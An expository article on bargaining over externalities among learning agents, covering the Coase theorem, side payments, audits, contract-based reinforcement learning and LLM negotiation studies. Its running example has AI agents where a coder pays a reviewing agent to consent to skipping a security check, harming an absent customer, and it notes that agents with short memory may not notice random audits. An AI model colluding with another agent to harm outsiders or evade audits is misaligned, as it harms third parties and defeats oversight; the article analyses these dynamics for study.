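# Bargaining over externalities among learning agents, and how audits change the equilibrium

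## What an externality, a bargain, an audit and an equilibrium are

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone who did not choose it. The textbook case is a mill that profits its owners but pollutes a river and kills the fish that people downstream rely on. Alfred Marshall developed the idea in the 1890s, and in the 1920s Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the damage, so that whoever causes it has to take it into account. The parties can also bargain. If the people downstream have something to offer the mill, a deal may clean up the river. But two parties may also agree on something that benefits them both and harms a third. Software agents that learn from reward can make either kind of deal, and the possibility of an inspection and a fine can change which one they settle on.

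Such agents already deal with one another, sometimes for different owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which copies of its Claude model traded the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in once trading began. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that language models can now inform or automate price setting, though it notes that the current reality of more autonomous agents "may be modest". Agents also check each other's work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 45,269 proposed code changes that one AI product wrote and another reviewed. These were only 1.6% of the agent-written changes it identified, but their number rose from almost none before April 2025 to 25,492 in the third quarter of that year.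 The two products may have the same owner, since one developer can run both, and humans may also have reviewed the changes.

### Two agents, one job and an outsider

Two agents, A and B, repeatedly do a job together. If they do it cleanly, each earns 5. If they do it the dirty way, A earns 9 and B earns 3, but a third party, C, loses 10. A needs B's consent to do it the dirty way, and if B refuses, they do it cleanly. For example, A might write software that B signs off, and C might be a customer whose data leaks because A and B skipped a security check.

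| How they do the job | A | B | C | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Dirty | 9 | 3 | −10 | 2 |

C is an outsider, a party harmed by a deal it had no say in. Welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, including outsiders', so it is 5 + 5 + 0 = 10 if the job is clean and 9 + 3 − 10 = 2 if it is dirty. Leaving out C would reverse the ranking, because A and B together earn 12 from the dirty job and 10 from the clean one.

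B also does worse when the job is dirty, but B can refuse. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes an externality as arising when an agent takes an action that benefits itself and harms others, particularly those with no part in the decision, without paying an appropriate cost. Here that harm is C's loss of 10.

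Not every loss to a bystander lowers welfare, though. If A and B charged so little that a rival lost its customers, the rival would suffer but the customers would gain. Economists call an effect that works through prices a pecuniary externality, as distinct from physical damage like the dead fish. When a price cartel overcharges, the sellers keep much of what buyers lose, but welfare still falls by the value of the sales that no longer happen. C's loss is simpler because nobody receives the 10.

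Adding payoffs also assumes that they share a common unit, such as money, and that a point lost by C counts as much as a point gained by A. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the payoff it pursues is only an estimate of what that person wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of staff, measured how closely the two matched. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

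A side payment is a transfer that one agent promises another in return for an action. Without side payments, B compares 5 with 3 and refuses, and A forgoes the extra 4 it would have earned. A side payment can change which row of the table occurs, but it cannot change the welfare figure in either row, because one agent receives whatever the other pays.

### Equilibrium and commitment

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the example without side payments, A proposes either the clean or the dirty way, and B's policy is either to consent to dirty proposals or to refuse them. If A proposes dirty and B consents, B gains by switching to refusal (5 instead of 3), so that pair is not an equilibrium. If A proposes clean and B would consent to dirty, A gains by switching to dirty (9 instead of 5), so that pair is not an equilibrium either.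 Both pairs in which B refuses are equilibria, and in both the job is done cleanly, which protects C only because B also happens to be better off that way.

That luck depends on the numbers. Suppose the dirty way paid B 6 instead. Now "A proposes dirty, B consents" is an equilibrium, with welfare of 9 + 6 − 10 = 5. "A proposes clean, B refuses dirty" is still an equilibrium, with welfare of 10, because A gains nothing from a proposal that B will turn down, and B loses nothing by its policy as long as A never proposes dirty. Many games have several equilibria like this, so someone who sets a rule for the agents has to consider the worst-case equilibrium, which is the one, among those the rule allows, that is worst for whoever set the rule.

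The clean equilibrium in that variant looks fragile because B would lose 1 every time it carried out its refusal, so A has reason to doubt that it would. Commitment, which means announcing a policy first and being bound to it, removes this doubt because others can respond to the policy instead of guessing what it is.

Experiments with agents built on large language models (LLMs) show the difference between a promise and a commitment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) put two agents on a board of coloured squares. An agent must use up a chip of the matching colour to move onto a red or blue square. Each agent starts with chips of only one of these colours, so on many boards at least one agent needs the other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. In one version, an agent can promise to cover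 its partner's later moves with its own chips, but the game does not enforce the promise. In another, the agents negotiate a contract that the game executes automatically, and an agent that cannot hand over a chip it owes scores zero. A further version lets an agent make a binding promise of a side payment of up to 20 of its own points, due when it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues found that contracts of this kind can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. But their game has two players and no outsider, so anything that raises the joint score also raises welfare. A contract between A and B may raise their joint score without raising welfare.

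### Audit

An audit is a costly check of an agent's conduct or report, made with some probability and followed by a penalty if it finds a violation. Because checks are costly, auditors rarely check everything. To fight cartels, for example, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority screens markets for suspicious patterns, pays informants up to £250,000, and can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover.

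A fine, like a side payment, leaves total welfare unchanged because it only moves money from A to the auditor. It doesn't compensate C unless someone passes the money on, but it makes the dirty row less attractive before A chooses. Nobody recovers the cost of checking, so an audit regime that prevents little harm can lower welfare. Audits also tend to produce mixed equilibria, in which agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. This is because constant checking would deter all cheating and make the checks wasteful, but everybody would cheat if the auditor never checked.

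### Three ways of learning

The definition of an equilibrium describes where play settles but doesn't specify how the agents get there. Learning agents usually start without knowing the payoffs and adjust their behavior as they receive rewards. What an audit can do depends a good deal on how they adjust.

**Regret minimisation.** An agent can compare what it earned with what it would have earned by sticking to one action throughout. The shortfall is its regret. After *T* rounds it equals

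$$R_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,s_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent took in round $t$, $s_t$ is what the others did, and $u$ is the agent's payoff. Suppose A proposes the dirty way ten times and B consents six times. B earns 6 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 38. Refusing every time would have earned 50, so B's regret is 12, or 1.2 a round. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. A common method gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that pay well, and picks actions with odds in proportion to their weights. B would drift towards refusal.

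The comparison holds the others' moves fixed, so it doesn't account for how they might have responded to a different choice. For example, if B had refused from the start, A might have stopped asking.

**Reinforcement learning that changes the weights.** Weights here are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds. *Learn to Memorize* (2025) describes the general method, in which an agent makes decisions, receives feedback and adjusts its strategy to maximise its cumulative reward. With a language model, developers typically run many attempts at a task, score them, and shift the weights so that the better-scoring responses become more likely. *MemPO* (2026) describes the technique as a central tool for improving LLM agents on complex tasks. What the agent learns this way outlasts the training run. If B learned to refuse over thousands of jobs, it would probably refuse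 on its first day in a new post, and it might go on refusing after the payoffs had changed, until somebody trained it again or something in its instructions prompted it to act differently.

**Learning in context.** A language model can also improve while its weights stay exactly as they are, by reading a record of what it did before and what reward followed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the loop: the model responds, receives a numerical score, and then faces the task again with its earlier responses and their scores in the prompt. In the notation of *Reward Is Enough* (2025), the agent draws its action from a policy,

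$$A_t\sim\pi_\theta(S_t,C_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S_t$ for the current situation and $C_t$ for the context. Since $\theta$ is fixed, any improvement has to come from the growing context.

*Reward Is Enough* cites a 2023 experiment by Laskin and colleagues in which a model still improved on choice problems whose best options were the opposite of those in its training. This makes it unlikely that the model was merely recalling answers from training. The experiment does not establish what computation the model performs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* hedges by calling the reinforcement learning "(apparent)".

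An agent of this kind can change course within a few rounds, but it can lose everything it learned if someone clears the record. According to *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), LLM agents typically choose each action based on their accumulated history, so the context in effect serves as the agent's state. Some systems keep only part of that history in context, and the agent has to retrieve the rest from outside storage. An agent can also combine both forms of learning, using habits from training together with a running record.

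### What an equilibrium prediction depends on

To predict what A and B will do, we have to decide which players to include, because the calculation covers only those players and the moves open to them. If C is included, it has 10 to lose and therefore a reason to make an offer. Under the Coase theorem, bargaining in this setting reaches an efficient outcome if trading costs nothing and every disputed right has an owner. If C is left out, its loss still counts towards welfare but doesn't affect anyone's choice.

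The prediction also depends on what each party can observe. B can refuse the dirty way only if it recognises it, and C can object only to a loss it can trace. Anthropic has some evidence of how easily people miss a loss. In two parallel runs of its market, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the even point. This was a pilot study of volunteers from one company, and even those who lost had agents negotiating for them. An outsider with no agent would presumably find a loss even harder to notice.

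What play converges to depends on how the agents learn. Ng and colleagues recount a classic result that play in a repeated game converges to an approximate equilibrium if every agent keeps beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays its best response. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy alone. The result requires a "grain of truth", which means each agent must give some probability to every strategy the others might use. An agent that starts out certain its partner will never refuse cannot learn otherwise by Bayes' rule. No-regret learners don't need such beliefs, but their guarantee is weaker in general. Their average play approaches a wider set, the coarse correlated equilibria, which can include outcomes that no equilibrium in the sense used here allows.

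Limited memory alone can make the prediction wrong for agents that learn in context. If an agent remembers its last 20 jobs and each job has a 1% chance of a random audit, the chance that it remembers no audits is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Unless its instructions mention the audits or its training taught it to expect them, it usually cannot tell its situation from one with no auditor.

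## Bargaining when the harmed party takes part

So far C has had no part in the decision. Suppose C can now talk to A and B, offer them money and rely on them to keep a deal. Doing the job the dirty way earns A and B only 2 more between them (12 instead of 10) and costs C 10, so doing it cleanly, with the right payments, can leave all three better off. Who pays whom depends on who has the right to decide.

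If C has a right to be free of the harm, A and B must buy C's permission to do the job the dirty way. C wants at least 10 for it and they would gain only 2, so they don't buy. If A and B have the right to do the job the dirty way, C must pay them to do it cleanly. They want at least 2, and C would pay up to 10. The job is done cleanly in every row below.

| Who holds the right | Payment | A and B together | C | Welfare |
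|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B, lowest price | C pays 2 | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| A and B, even split of the gain | C pays 6 | 16 | −6 | 10 |
| A and B, highest price | C pays 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

The last three rows assume that A and B would otherwise agree on the dirty way, which requires A to pay B for its consent.

### The Coase theorem

Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960, as a challenge to Pigou's tax. He saw the problem as reciprocal, since if a neighbour's cattle eat a farmer's crops, protecting the farmer means restricting the neighbour. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, state the theorem in two parts. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties can reach a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They also reach the same optimum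 whoever holds the right at the start.

Coase's paper contains no equations, but the proof is short. Let $h$ be the amount of the harmful activity, $\phi_1(h)$ its value to the party that causes it and $\phi_2(h)$ its value to the harmed party. Left alone, the first party picks the $h^*$ that is best for itself. Now let the harmed party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it owns the right, it can charge at most $\phi_1(h)-\phi_1(0)$ for permission, so it chooses $h$ to maximise

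$$\phi_2(h)+\phi_1(h)-\phi_1(0).$$

If the other side owns the right, the harmed party has to pay $\phi_1(h^*)-\phi_1(h)$ in compensation, and it maximises

$$\phi_2(h)+\phi_1(h)-\phi_1(h^*).$$

The two expressions differ only by a constant, so the same $h$ maximises both. In the example, the sum $\phi_1+\phi_2$ is 10 for a clean job and 2 for a dirty one. C pays exactly 2 when A and B hold the right, because this version of the proof lets C make the only offer.

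Deryugina and colleagues identify five assumptions in the proof: the parties know each other's payoffs, they maximise those payoffs, striking the deal costs nothing, the payments don't change how much anyone cares about the harm, and people value a right equally whether or not they already own it. The assumption about payments also raises a practical problem, because C must have the money to pay. If A and B held the right and C had only 1 to spend, C could not buy a clean job, however much it stood to lose.

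Human subjects usually reach efficient outcomes when an experimenter supplies these conditions. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Deryugina and colleagues describe, one participant had the right to choose the payoffs and the other could offer money to influence the choice. When everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right, 89.5% of 114 decisions were Pareto optimal. The rate fell substantially when participants had limited information or two people held the right jointly.

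### Parties that have to learn their payoffs

Learning agents start without the knowledge that the proof takes for granted. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, ask whether the theorem survives. They use a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of $K$ actions and sees only the noisy reward of the action it picked. An upstream player chooses action $a$ and earns $v^{\text{up}}(a)$ on average. A downstream player chooses $b$ and earns $v^{\text{down}}(a,b)$, so it depends on what happens upstream. Neither player knows these averages. Over $T$ rounds, the welfare regret is the gap between the best possible total and the total they actually earn:

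$$R^{\text{sw}}_T=T\max_{a,b}\left[v^{\text{up}}(a)+v^{\text{down}}(a,b)\right]-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v^{\text{up}}(A_t)+v^{\text{down}}(A_t,B_t)\right].$$

The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if this grows more slowly than $T$, but not if it grows in proportion to $T$.

Scheid and colleagues prove that the loss persists if the players cannot make transfers. They assume that the upstream player has a single favourite action, and that welfare under this action is below the best possible level whatever the downstream player does. A no-regret upstream player ends up choosing its favourite action in nearly every round, and each of those rounds loses at least a fixed amount of welfare. In the running example, treat A and B as one upstream player that earns 10 from clean and 12 from dirty. It learns to choose dirty, which makes welfare 8 lower than it could be on each job, so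 the loss over 1,000 jobs is about 8,000. C might still have no regret, because its regret is calculated taking the behaviour of A and B as given.

Transfers change this result. Before each round, the downstream player can now attach a payment to one of the upstream player's actions. The smallest payment that makes action $a$ worth choosing is

$$\tau^\star_a=\max_{a'}v^{\text{up}}(a')-v^{\text{up}}(a),$$

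which is 12 − 10 = 2 for a clean job. C doesn't know this number, but it can find it by the policy that Scheid and colleagues call BELGIC:

1. C offers a fixed payment for one action, say clean, and leaves the offer unchanged for a batch of about $T^\alpha$ rounds.
2. C counts how often A and B take the offer. If they mostly take it, C tries a lower payment in the next batch, and if they mostly refuse, a higher one. Starting from a range of 0 to 12, C would offer 6 (they accept), 3 (they accept), 1.5 (they refuse) and 2.25 (they accept), and so close in on 2. A mixed response means the offer is already near the threshold, and the search stops.
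3. C repeats the search for every action until it knows each price to within roughly $1/T^\beta$, and then adds a small margin so that A and B almost always accept.
4. For the remaining rounds, C runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on its own payoffs minus these prices. A clean job costs it about 2 and a dirty one 10, so it settles on clean.

The last step leads C to the welfare optimum because the price of an action includes what the upstream player gives up. C's payoff minus the price is $v^{\text{down}}(a,b)+v^{\text{up}}(a)$ minus a constant, as in Coase's case.

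The guarantee requires the upstream player to learn reliably. Over any batch of $t$ rounds with steady offers, its regret must, with high probability, stay below a constant times $t^\kappa$, where $\kappa<1$. The downstream player must know upper bounds for that constant and for $\kappa$, and must make the batches long enough for the precision it wants ($\beta/\alpha<1-\kappa$). The upstream player's payoffs must also lie in a known range, which Scheid and colleagues scale to $[0,1]$. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours actions whose rewards might still turn out to be high, satisfies the regret condition with $\kappa=1/2$. With $\alpha=3/4$ and $\beta=1/4$, the welfare regret is then about $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

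That is sublinear, but the average loss per round falls only like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The simulation in the paper, with ten possible production levels, ran for 5 million rounds. Play moved to the welfare optimum once the firms could make transfers, but few pairs of businesses will ever repeat the same job that many times.

Jobs can also affect later jobs. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, extends the method to a setting where each action changes the state of the world as well as the current payoffs. The payment for action $a$ in state $s$ now has to cover the future too:

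$$\tau^\star_s(a)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is what the agent expects to earn in total if it takes $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. If a dirty job today also saved A and B 1 tomorrow, for instance, C would have to pay 3 instead of 2.

Helou's mechanism has the same two phases. The paying party first searches for the right payment in every state, then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on its own rewards minus those payments. Welfare regret grows as $T^\alpha+T^\gamma+T^\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ counts episodes, $\kappa$ again describes how well the agent learns, $\gamma$ describes the algorithm in the second phase, and all three exponents are below 1. The mechanism works only if every state recurs about $T^\alpha$ times per batch, so C can't search for the right payment for a catastrophic leak that can happen only once. Helou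 doesn't simulate this mechanism, but does simulate a fixed subsidy for a low-pollution action, which raised welfare and reduced pollution with a simple learning agent.

### Contracts that change the rewards

Agents could sign a contract that covers everything they will do, instead of offering payments one action at a time. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, study this in Markov games, where several agents act in each state and their actions determine both their rewards and the next state. One agent proposes a contract and every other agent can veto it. The contract lists who pays whom for every state and every combination of actions, and it can include a payment on signing. It changes what each action earns but doesn't forbid any action.

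They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Under a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better against a cooperator (−1 instead of −1.5) and against a defector (−1.5 instead of −2). Both players will sign, because they get −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

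Christoffersen and colleagues prove the general theorem that, with sufficiently rich contracts and full observation, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form an equilibrium from every state the game could reach. This excludes threats that nobody would carry out, such as B's threat to refuse in the variant where B gets 6 from the dirty way.

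"Rich" means that the proposer can choose any pattern of transfers up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the agents' discount factor (not Helou's exponent). This limit equals the most an agent could earn over the entire game, so the contract can make deviations unattractive. Full observation means that everyone sees the state and the contract can also depend on everyone's actions. Without the actions, it might be impossible to tell whom to fine. The state alone is enough if every deviation leads to a state that reveals who deviated.

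The variant with B at 6 shows why the theorem holds. Without a contract, the job is dirty and A, B and C get 9, 6 and −10. The best possible total is 10. If C proposes a contract, A and B will reject anything that leaves them below 9 and 6, so C can get at most 10 − 9 − 6 = −5. C gets exactly that by paying A 4 and B 1 for a clean job. A and B are then indifferent and might refuse, but C could win them over by paying each slightly more. No equilibrium can have them refuse, because C could always reduce the extra payment and still have the contract accepted, so it would have no best offer. Any contract A and B would accept with a total below 10 would leave C with less than −5, so C has no reason to propose one.

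Whoever proposes keeps the whole gain. If A proposes instead, it can charge C 10 for a clean job and pass 1 to B. A then gets 14, B gets 6 and C gets −10, which is no better for C than the dirty job. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the unfairness and show that the optimum can fail if two or more agents may propose, because an agent could use one contract to improve its payoff from rejecting the next. The theorem's optimum also includes only the payoffs of agents in the game, so C has no guarantee if A and B sign alone.

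In one of their experiments, the harmed party takes part in the bargaining. An ambulance loses 100 for every step it waits behind slower cars, while each car loses only 1 per step. The ambulance can propose a contract that pays cars for staying behind it and charges them for staying ahead. Agents trained with this contract reached much higher total rewards than agents trained separately. However, the designers wrote the contract in advance and left the agents a single number to negotiate, a far narrower range of contracts than the theorem allows. In more complicated games, ordinary training often failed to find good contracts, but agents did better when they first practised under randomly chosen ones.

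### Where bargaining breaks down

The veto in these contracts matters because side payments can undo efficient play when each player can commit to them unilaterally, as the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the result with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The first number in each pair is the first driver's payoff.

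| First driver, second driver | Original payoffs | After the first driver's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| Straight, swerve | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Straight, straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

The best outcome has a total of 3, with the first driver swerving, and it is an equilibrium. Suppose the first driver pledges to pay the second 20 if exactly that happens. Swerving is now so expensive that the first driver will go straight whatever the second does. The pledge therefore works as a threat, and the second driver has to swerve. The total falls to 2, while the first driver gains 1 and never pays the 20.

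Geffner and colleagues propose a remedy in which players make pledges in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. Suppose two players each get 0 if both choose action A and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. In each of six rounds, the first player can pledge to give the second 1 if both choose B, which changes the payoffs from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If anyone departs from the plan, the pledging stops and both play A. No single pledge is large enough to stop this fallback from being an equilibrium. More generally, Geffner and colleagues prove that if a game has an equilibrium that survives small changes to the payoffs, any division of the maximum welfare that improves on it for every player is possible with a small enough cap. But this only shows that a good equilibrium exists. The players still have to find it and agree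 on a division, and the procedure may have bad equilibria as well.

Bargaining is also harder when many people share the harm, an objection that economists associate with Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson. Suppose C is split into ten customers who lose 1 each, and A and B will keep the job clean for 2. Each customer can pledge 0.5. The deal goes ahead if at least four do, and otherwise they all keep their money. Together the customers would gain by paying 2 to avoid losing 10, but each would rather let four others pay. In the equilibrium where all ten choose at random with the same odds, each pledges about 30% of the time, and the deal goes ahead only about 35% of the time. In other equilibria exactly four pay, but somebody has to decide which four. A customer also has no reason to pledge if nobody else does.

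Field evidence also suggests that larger groups find it harder to reach agreement. Deryugina and colleagues cite research on companies drawing from shared oil fields, in which groups of four or five could negotiate an agreement. Groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups could not agree at all.

There are ways around this. If A and B could run the security check for one customer at a time, and each customer's harm didn't depend on the others, ten separate bargains would work. The party causing the harm can also organise the bargaining. In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about fly ash from its plant. Or a representative can bargain for everyone, as four governments did in 1972 when they agreed to pay a French mining company to put less chloride into the Rhine. The Netherlands,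 which is downstream, paid 34% of the cost, and France paid 30%.

Private information can block a deal even between two parties. Suppose C thinks it equally likely that A and B need 2 or 9 to stay clean. An offer of 9 always works but saves C only 1. An offer of 2 works half the time and saves C 8 when it does, for an average of 4. C therefore offers 2, and half the time the job is dirty even though C would have lost less by paying 9. Repetition helps because C can search for the true price, as in BELGIC. But A and B could then refuse good offers so that C's search settles on a higher price. The regret condition of Scheid and colleagues rules this out, because refusing a profitable offer throughout a batch would cause more regret than the condition allows. The condition is plausible for a simple bandit algorithm but much less so for an agent that plans ahead.

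### Whether AI agents make bargaining cheap

In 2025, Peyman Shahidi and colleagues named the idea that software agents might make bargaining less costly the "Coasean Singularity". Wyse and colleagues summarise it as the claim that agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs and allow efficient agreements tailored to the parties. Two studies from 2026 measured how well language models bargain.

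CT-Bench, a board game by Wyse and colleagues, tests whether agents can agree and keep their word. Six models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they earned 77% of the maximum joint score on average. They also failed to honour 32% of their promises to cover a partner's move, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When the game automatically enforced contracts, the joint score rose to 89%.

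Whether a contract helped depended on its form. On the 20 boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic one, and 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model interpreted it at every turn. Players apparently relied too much on the ordinary-language contracts and made fewer of the additional trades they still needed.

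C's situation resembles the 40 boards where one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs help. Without contracts, no game on these boards left both players better off than if they had not interacted. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player's didn't change significantly. A stronger player that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to sign. Most models played each board only once, and more capable models may well do better.

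In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and the later they agreed, the less their payoffs were worth.

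In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit before any discount for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. After discounting, they kept only 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. The discount is partly artificial, since two programs can exchange an offer in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. If delay reduces profit only slightly, the results support the claim that agents can bargain at low cost.

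The models do less well on reliability and fairness. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In the running example, C could similarly pay anywhere between 2 and 10, depending on which models the parties use.

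These negotiations, like those in CT-Bench, have no outsider, and both experiments give the agents much of what real parties have to find out. Liang and Xu put the payoff formulas and the odds of high demand in the prompt. Trade was also profitable whether demand was high or low, so the buyer's secret never made it rational to risk losing the deal, whereas it was rational for C to take that risk when it offered 2. Ten customers with ten agents could exchange pledges at almost no cost, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

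Making offers easy to exchange also doesn't settle who holds the right. Deryugina and colleagues find that disputes over this are a major reason environmental conflicts go to court instead of being settled by bargaining. American litigants have gone to the Supreme Court over the meaning of "discharge", "fill material" and "navigable waterway". If the law is unclear about whether A and B owe C a security check, each side can reasonably wait for the other to pay for it.

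## Bargaining when the harmed party is absent

Suppose only A and B negotiate. C makes no offers, signs nothing and may not know about the job. Without side payments, B refuses the dirty way, which pays it 3 instead of 5. But if A can pay B an amount $s$ for its consent, A ends up with $9-s$ and B with $3+s$. Both get more than 5 if $s$ is between 2 and 4.

| Deal | A | B | C | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
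| No deal, clean job | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Dirty job, A pays 2 | 7 | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| Dirty job, A pays 3 | 6 | 6 | −10 | 2 |
| Dirty job, A pays 4 | 5 | 7 | −10 | 2 |

If A and B split the gain equally, A pays B 3 and each ends up with 6, while welfare falls from 10 to 2. The ability to bargain created the harm to C, who was safe before only because A had no way to pay B.

C's loss doesn't affect the deal. A and B together gain 2 from the dirty way, so they would sign even if C stood to lose 1,000. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues doesn't protect C either, because the equilibrium it describes maximises only the payoffs of the players in the game.

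Here too, A can use the price search of Scheid and colleagues to find the smallest payment that B accepts, which is 5 − 3 = 2. A then keeps almost the whole gain.

A and B's distrust of each other might protect C. Suppose A promises to pay 3 after the job, and B thinks A will keep the promise with probability $p$. B expects $3+3p$ from consenting, so it consents only if $p$ is above two thirds. In the board game of Wyse and colleagues, models kept 68% of their promises on average. At that rate B would expect 5.04, barely more than the 5 it gets by refusing. A contract that pays out automatically would remove B's doubt, so C would lose this protection.

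### Economic models of such deals

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies one party, the principal, that offers separate contracts to several others, each of whom cares about what the rest sign. Let $x_i$ be the trade that party $i$ makes with the principal, $u_i$ its payoff before paying, and $f$ the principal's payoff before it collects any money. If the offers are public and binding, party $i$ will pay at most the difference between signing and refusing while the others sign. A principal that charges this maximum earns

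$$f(x)+\sum_i u_i(x)-\sum_i u_i(0,x_{-i}).$$

The first two terms add up to welfare. The last term is what the parties would get by refusing, and the principal gains by making it smaller. Public contracts are therefore inefficient when they affect people who refuse to sign. If some people's signing makes refusal worse for the rest, the principal can profit from a deal that lowers welfare. This harms those who refuse, and also those who sign, because they accept worse terms than they otherwise would.

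*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives an example of a monopolist with 100 customers and a potential rival that needs 15 of them to operate efficiently. If 86 customers promise not to buy from the rival, only 14 are left and the rival stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the monopolist can collect the signatures for almost nothing, even if every customer would have paid less with a rival in the market. There can also be an equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a customer who expects the others to refuse could lose by signing.

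Segal finds a different source of inefficiency when offers are private. The principal and one party can change their contract without the others seeing it, and they ignore how this affects those who have already signed.

Everyone harmed in Segal's model receives an offer, but in 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton described a deal made at the expense of a company that has not yet entered the market. As Moen and Riis summarise the argument, a buyer and a seller may agree on high damages for breaking their contract in order to extract money from future suppliers.

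For example, a buyer values a product at 100 and the current seller can make it for 50. A rival may appear later, with a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, the seller charges 100 if no cheaper rival appears. If the rival's cost is below 50, it wins the sale at a price of 50. Under a contract, the buyer agrees to pay the seller 75 for the product, or 50 in damages if it buys elsewhere. A rival then has to charge 25 or less to win the sale, because the buyer must also pay the damages.

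| Average result | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival makes the sale | 50% | 25% |
| Buyer's gain | 25 | 25 |
| Seller's profit | 25 | 31.25 |
| Rival's profit | 12.5 | 3.125 |
| Welfare | 62.5 | 59.375 |

A slightly lower contract price would give the buyer a share of the gain. The deal is profitable because an efficient rival would otherwise have kept a large profit. The damages force such a rival to cut its price, and they also keep out rivals with costs between 25 and 50, who would have produced more cheaply than the seller.

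This depends on the buyer and seller not renegotiating the damages. Suppose a rival with a cost of 40 offers the product for 49. The buyer and seller together save 1 by accepting, so the seller should waive enough of the damages to let the sale happen. The rival can foresee this and charge almost 50, as it would without a contract. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that Aghion and Bolton's result no longer holds if the model adds only renegotiation, but holds again if it also includes investment. Damages are then too high from society's point of view if the rival has market power and the two parties can observe the seller's cost but can't prove it in court.

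Moen and Riis add that entering a market is costly. If damages take away the profit that would have repaid this cost, the rival may never enter, leaving the buyer and seller nobody to extract money from. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, find that when there are many buyers and no single one affects the rival's decision to enter, a seller can still profitably use breakup fees to keep the rival out, however efficient the rival is. In their model, banning these fees benefits consumers, and it raises welfare unless the rival is only about as efficient as the seller.

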